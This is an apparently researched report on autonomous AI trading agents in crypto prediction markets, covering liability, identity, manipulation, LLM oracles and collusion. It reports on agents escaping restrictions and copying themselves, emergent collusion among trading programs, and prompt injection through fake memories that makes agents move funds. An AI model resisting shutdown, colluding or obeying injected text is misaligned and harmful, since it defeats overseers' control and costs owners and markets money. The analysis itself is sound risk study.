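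Proposals for prevention include testing agents for a tendency to create scams or hide transactions before developers give them wallets, and testing all agents for the ability to learn to use cryptocurrency unaided. Other proposals are spending limits, human signatures, reversible transactions, better monitoring, and kill switches in the contracts that agents deploy. A kill switch has to be in the contract from the start, so it would help much more with accidents than with an owner who wants the contract to keep running.

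Marino and Juels concede that the harms would be milder because exchanges check identities when people convert crypto to cash, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, the public ledger helps investigators, and some contracts have escape hatches. Critics might also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that AI agents can operate at scale, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The critics are more convincing about Omenstrat, since a simple bot could do most of what it does, but the reply is much stronger for a general-purpose agent with a wallet.

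Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, so the two works aren't fully independent. The survey calls agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents." Someone might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey cites tests in which models copied themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole process, partly because of identity checks. Models have improved quickly, so those failures may be weak evidence of what the newest ones can do.

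The survey argues that a wallet gives an agent neither intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on its own perception and learning, nor execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet automates payments, but whoever runs the agent's server can still turn the agent off. An Omenstrat agent on a laptop fits this description well. To become unstoppable, it would need somewhere else to run and a key that its owner couldn't use.

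### Who is responsible for a harmful trade

Suppose a Polystrat agent makes a trade that a court later finds unlawful, and the person on the other side loses $500. The agent can't be the defendant, because it isn't a legal person. The possible defendants are the user, the developer, the prediction broker and the holders of OLAS.

The user is the obvious candidate to answer for an agent, because they funded it, chose its strategy and kept the power to stop it. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats the human or institution behind an agent as the legal principal and asks whether each economically important step stayed within their instructions. This is hard to judge when the user's instruction was to leave Polystrat on its default "risky" setting. Many market offences also require intent or recklessness, and a user who started the agent and left it unattended may have had neither.

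California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI. If they are sued for negligence, they can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss. The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers and deployers of AI systems, but its definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That exclusion probably covers someone betting their own savings through Pearl.

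Valory, the developer, might be liable if a defect in its software caused the trade. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But they cover only injury, property damage and loss of data, so they don't cover a purely financial loss like the $500.

Valory's continuing work may expose it to more legal risk than the original code does. Allen and colleagues discuss the prosecutions of developers of Tornado Cash, a service that obscured the origin of cryptocurrency. Those cases were argued more over whether maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business than over who first wrote its smart contracts. Valory distributes Pearl and keeps improving its agents' strategies, so it couldn't easily claim that its involvement ended when it published the code.

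The prediction broker sold a probability but didn't choose the trade. Its operator would be easy to hold responsible for knowingly selling false forecasts, but hard to hold responsible for an honest mistake. OpenAI, which may have supplied the model behind the forecast, is one step further removed from the trade.

A US case suggests that token holders may be personally liable for what a DAO does. Ooki DAO ran a system for leveraged crypto trading without registering with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. In June 2023, a federal court in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and that the CFTC could sue it as it would any person. The court ordered the DAO to pay a penalty of $643,542 and shut down its website. In a related settlement with the founders, the CFTC said that token holders who voted were members of the association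 and could be personally liable for its debts. One CFTC commissioner objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance.

The judgment has limited weight as a precedent. Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the court ruled against it by default, and it penalized the DAO, not individual voters. Ooki DAO also controlled the trading system, while OLAS holders vote on rewards and network rules, and each user runs their own trading agent. A court would have to decide whether paying agents to be active counts as taking part in what they do. If it does, holders who vote would be more exposed to liability than those who don't.

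Hu and Rong argue that responsibility is lost across the layers of a decentralised system because each provider can say another is responsible. This is less true of the standard Olas agent, because one person, the user, fills the identifiable role of operator. The argument applies better to an agent owned by a DAO and run by four operators in four countries.

### What an on-chain identity tells an investigator

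The person who lost $500 must first find out who the user is. Quicknode's *kotron-kulot85 by Olas* shows the ERC-8004 record of an Omenstrat trader. It gives the agent's wallet address, registration date (4 February 2026), last activity and purpose (trading on Omen). It also shows two positive reviews, both from the same client, and no independent validations. It doesn't name an owner, operator or country, or identify the version of the code or the AI model.

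The wallet address is the most useful clue to who runs an agent, because an investigator can trace where its money came from. If the money came through an exchange or a card payment, the company involved may know the customer's name. Pearl users who pay by card are therefore probably easier to find than the typical crypto trader. Someone who installs the agent from the command line and funds it with crypto would leave fewer traces.

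A registry also can't ensure that its entries are true. Allen and colleagues point out that reputation records what has already gone wrong, and that a bad reputation means little if the operator is anonymous.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes a fuller identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent behaves over time, a cryptographic identifier, and a signed link to the person who answers for its actions. Olas agents already have an identifier, but they lack the link to a person, which matters most to someone seeking compensation. The fingerprint and the behavior record would be hard to keep current, because trading agents switch between prediction tools and Valory updates their code.

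Trusted hardware could help show whether the Omenstrat program or a person with a copy of its key made a trade. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes hardware signatures, which prove that particular code carried out an action inside a secure processor. But sealing the key inside the processor would also take away the user's direct control of the money, which is one of the simplest ways to intervene.

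Gong discusses "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. These would probably work best at exchanges, card processors and companies like Polymarket, which can turn away an agent with no accountable person behind it.

Hu and Fangting explored a stricter version in a piece of speculative design. They invented a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every on-chain agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and then looked for ways around it. The system needed a reliable way to confirm that an owner had died, and attackers could profit by faking a death. Stronger checks brought back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid. In the last round, an agent met every requirement by presenting a fake human as its owner.

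## Misuse and market manipulation

There seems to be no public report that anyone has used Olas agents to rig a market or has stolen from one of the agents. However, a person could use agents to manipulate a market, an outsider could hijack an agent, agents could distort prices without anybody intending it, or an agent could make an expensive mistake.

The clean record is only weak evidence of safety, because there is so little to steal. Valory's sample settings cap each Omenstrat bet at 2 xDAI, or about $2. If each of the 375 agents active in June 2026 held 10 xDAI, a thief who emptied every wallet would get about $3,750. Smaller thefts could go unnoticed, since an owner who found 5 xDAI missing might blame bad bets. Three years without a reported theft does make it less likely that there is an easy way to empty all the wallets at once, but it doesn't show that agents holding thousands of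 dollars each would be as safe.

In early 2026, security researchers spent 18 days searching 40 of Olas's contracts for flaws in a competition. Code4rena's *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) lists 11 high-severity and 12 medium-severity flaws. Some could have cost the network money when it traded its own tokens, and others put deposits at risk. These are audit findings, not attacks, and they concern the governance, token and registry contracts, not the trading program. Immunefi's *Autonolas* (2022) lists a maximum reward of $5,000 for reporting a new flaw, so someone who could steal more than that has a financial reason not to report it.

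### One network on every side of the market

Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) praises an economy in which Olas agents open markets, supply the probabilities, place the bets and settle the results "with minimal human input". Olas advertises "eliminating human participation" as an advantage. Letting agents both bet and settle the results can create a conflict of interest, which is why most sports forbid referees to bet on their own matches.

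On Omen, one person could in principle run a market creator, a prediction broker, several traders and a closer. A broker receives the traders' questions before they bet, so its operator could buy Yes shares first, send out a high estimate and sell once the traders' bets had pushed up the price. A closer's operator could post a false result that paid their own traders.

This is harder because people approve the questions, traders tend to drop a tool whose forecasts keep turning out wrong, and anyone can challenge a false result by doubling the deposit. Omen can also use Kleros, a service whose jurors vote on disputes. But somebody has to be watching to challenge a result, and few people would watch a market worth a few dollars.

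Valory's closer compares strangers' answers with a broker's verdict and challenges those that look wrong. But it accepts answers as authoritative if they come from a list of trusted addresses supplied by its operator. This saves money on predictions, though it also means the closer won't catch somebody on the list who has bet on the market and cheats.

Valory wrote standard software for all of these roles, and Omenstrat by default bets only on markets from one creator. There is no evidence that Valory or anyone else has abused this arrangement. Obvious improvements would be a public list of each agent's operator and a rule that nobody may settle a market they have bet on.

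Outsiders could exploit the traders too, because Omenstrat's code and default settings are public. Allen and colleagues point out that if a shared investment algorithm's strategy is public, strangers can copy it or trade ahead of it, and if it is secret, insiders can. Someone could pay perhaps a cent for the same forecast the traders are about to buy, then bet before they do. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that pending transactions on public blockchains are often visible before they go through, so that person may even see the trades coming.

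Market manipulation on Omen would bring only a tiny profit. The potential profit is far larger on Polymarket, where monthly trading is $4.3 billion according to a figure Olas used to promote Pearl Connect. But Olas agents are probably too few to move the price of a popular market there.

### When traders share a wrong estimate

Prices can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because many traders may buy their forecasts from the same broker.

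Suppose the true chance of an interest rate cut is 50%, but a popular broker tells everyone it is 70%. The market opens with 10 Yes shares and 10 No shares, each priced at 0.50. Traders arrive one at a time, and each stakes 1 xDAI on Yes, minus Omen's 2% fee, as long as a Yes share costs less than the 0.70 traders think it is worth.

| Trader | Yes shares received | Price of Yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
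| 1 | 1.87 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.69 |

A sixth trader would have to pay about 0.72 a share, so it stays out. The first five have spent 5.05 xDAI on 8.19 shares, including 0.01 each for the forecast. With a true chance of 50%, those shares are worth 4.09 xDAI on average, so the group's expected loss is about 0.96. Nearly all of that goes to whoever funded the market, which may well be another Olas agent.

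Someone who saw the price of 0.69 might think that five agents had each judged a rate cut likely, when there was only one opinion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders if their errors are independent, but warns that traders running the same model may share their errors.

Omenstrat's design makes shared errors fairly likely. About nine times in ten, each trader uses the tool with the best record. If five traders rank the same tool first, the chance that all five use it is at least 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even traders with different tools may rely on the same OpenAI model or news stories.

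Anyone who recognizes that the Yes price is too high can profit by buying No, which pushes the Yes price back down. In a busy Polymarket market, this would probably happen quickly. On Omen, where many of the other traders use the same tools, the price could stay too high until the market closes.

### Language models as referees

Olas's closers also ask a broker what happened, so a language model's mistake can decide who gets paid. Chainlink, a company that supplies blockchains with outside data, published an early test of this using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that GPT-4o settled 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy. Allen and colleagues compare this with 98.2% for the answers that people submit to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's markets. At those rates, GPT-4o would make about 178 mistakes over 1,660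 questions, and UMA would make about 30. GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions, but language models did worse when they had to work out the order of events or count how often a politician said a word.

Newer models do better. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets in which somebody had disputed the proposed result. GPT-4o agreed with UMA's final decision in 78% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88%, and DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the five, in just under 90%.

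In disputed markets, UMA's decision isn't always a good measure of the truth. One market, with more than $200 million in trading, was on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters decided that this was not a suit, and many traders were furious. A model that is better at finding facts wouldn't necessarily be better at settling that dispute.

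*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models could correct one another. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The best single model got 82.4% right, and a vote weighted by confidence got 83.4%. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers after confident models argued against them.

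Voting helped so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. If forecasting errors are similarly correlated, Olas traders wouldn't get independent opinions just by choosing brokers with different models.

However, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Valory's closer could settle only the questions on which three models agree in this way and leave the rest to people. Kota used small or older models, so the best models of late 2026 could probably handle more of the questions without people.

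### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs might also learn to compete less with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Other people trade at random, a large group of investors responds to the price but not to news, and a market maker sets the price. If one informed trader buys heavily, the price moves towards the true value, leaving less profit for the others. As a group, the informed traders earn most when they all trade less heavily.

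Each informed trader used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a score for every action and updates it after each round. Leaving out the part that deals with future profits, the rule is:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × latest profit

Here, *α* is the forgetting rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than they would have under competition. Prices also became less accurate, and the market became harder to trade in.

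The programs came to collude in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices reflected the asset's value poorly, they learned to punish greed. If the price moved suspiciously far, they all traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. In other conditions this strategy didn't work, and the programs held back because they had wrongly learned that bold trades were unprofitable. The results of such trades are erratic. Suppose a bold trade has a score of 10, then loses 10 in one unlucky round. If *α* is 0.5, its score drops to 0, and the program may never try it again and learn that it is usually profitable. If *α* is 0.01, the score drops only to 9.8. Dou and colleagues call this second route collusion through "artificial stupidity".

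The other investors lose money whether or not the trading is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it requires agreement and intent. The objection to the word is fair, and the distinction could matter in court.

Nobody seems to have looked for this kind of collusion on Omen or Polymarket. Omenstrat lacks the main condition for it, because it doesn't learn from its profits how boldly to bet. It also has little private information to protect, since anyone can buy the same forecasts, and Omen's price comes from a fixed formula instead of a market maker's decisions. But Omenstrat's owners all run much the same program, and Dou and colleagues made collusion easier by giving all their traders the same algorithm.

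Polymarket is a closer match, because some traders there surely have private information and some may use programs that learn. In a busy market, though, newcomers would tend to compete away the extra profit. Polystrat is worth watching because Valory improves its strategies centrally. If Valory tuned those strategies to maximise the agents' combined profit, the agents could stop competing with each other even if nobody planned it.

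Experiments with agents that set product prices suggest that a network of near-identical agents is more likely to keep prices above the competitive level than a mixed one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical language-model agents settled on an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive level, and did so in all ten runs. In runs that involved Q-learning, prices ended only 2% or 8% above that level. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), some other learning algorithms reached competitive prices.

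### Hijacked agents and expensive mistakes

Crypto agents outside Olas have lost money. AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about $100,000 to a thief in 2025. That year, Patlan and colleagues showed in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that attackers could make agents built on ElizaOS, a popular framework, transfer funds against their owners' wishes. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, lost $450,000 without being attacked when it sent a mistaken tip.

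Omenstrat takes only two numbers from its language model, so false text could do little more than make it bet on the wrong side. Its cap on bet size would limit a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's.

The brokers are a more worrying target because text that fooled a popular broker's model could mislead all its customers. If 375 traders each bet the maximum of 2 xDAI, they would put 750 xDAI on the wrong side, enough to overwhelm a small Omen market. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to AI agents that handle money, describes how a language model's failure can spread in this way and harm a market.

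Pearl Connect is more exposed to prompt injection, which is why Olas warned about it when Connect launched in August 2026. Lagonsin reports that an attack could also expose sensitive information on the user's computer, which for some people would include an Omenstrat agent's key. Connect keeps its own keys outside the AI session, but that doesn't help if the model prepares a harmful transaction and Pearl signs it.

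### Bet limits and trading rules

Bet limits are probably Olas's most useful safeguard, because they reduce the loss whether the cause is an attack, a bad forecast or a bug. But they apply to each bet and don't restrict how many an agent makes. An agent that made ten bets of 2 xDAI each could put 20 xDAI at risk in a day, and one person can run many agents. The closer's deposit limit of 0.04 xDAI protects its owner's money, but it also lets a cheat who is willing to deposit more outlast the closer, unless somebody else steps in.

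Public records make it easier to catch manipulation afterwards. An investigator could check whether a broker's wallet bet before its customers did, or whether a closer settled a market in which a linked wallet held shares. But a careful manipulator would try to avoid these checks by using wallets with no visible connection.

Trading rules mostly apply to companies. In the US, the Commodity Exchange Act bans manipulation and wash trading (trades with oneself that fake activity) on CFTC-regulated prediction markets, including when software places the orders. CFTC rules also require regulated exchanges such as Kalshi to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. Polymarket allows bots and publishes an interface for them, but it can block accounts that break its rules. It is less clear how far the US requirements apply to its international exchange on the Polygon blockchain.

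EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Someone running Polystrat at home is probably not an investment firm, so these duties wouldn't apply. On Omen, no company monitors orders or suspends traders. To enforce a rule there, a regulator would first have to find the person behind the wallet.
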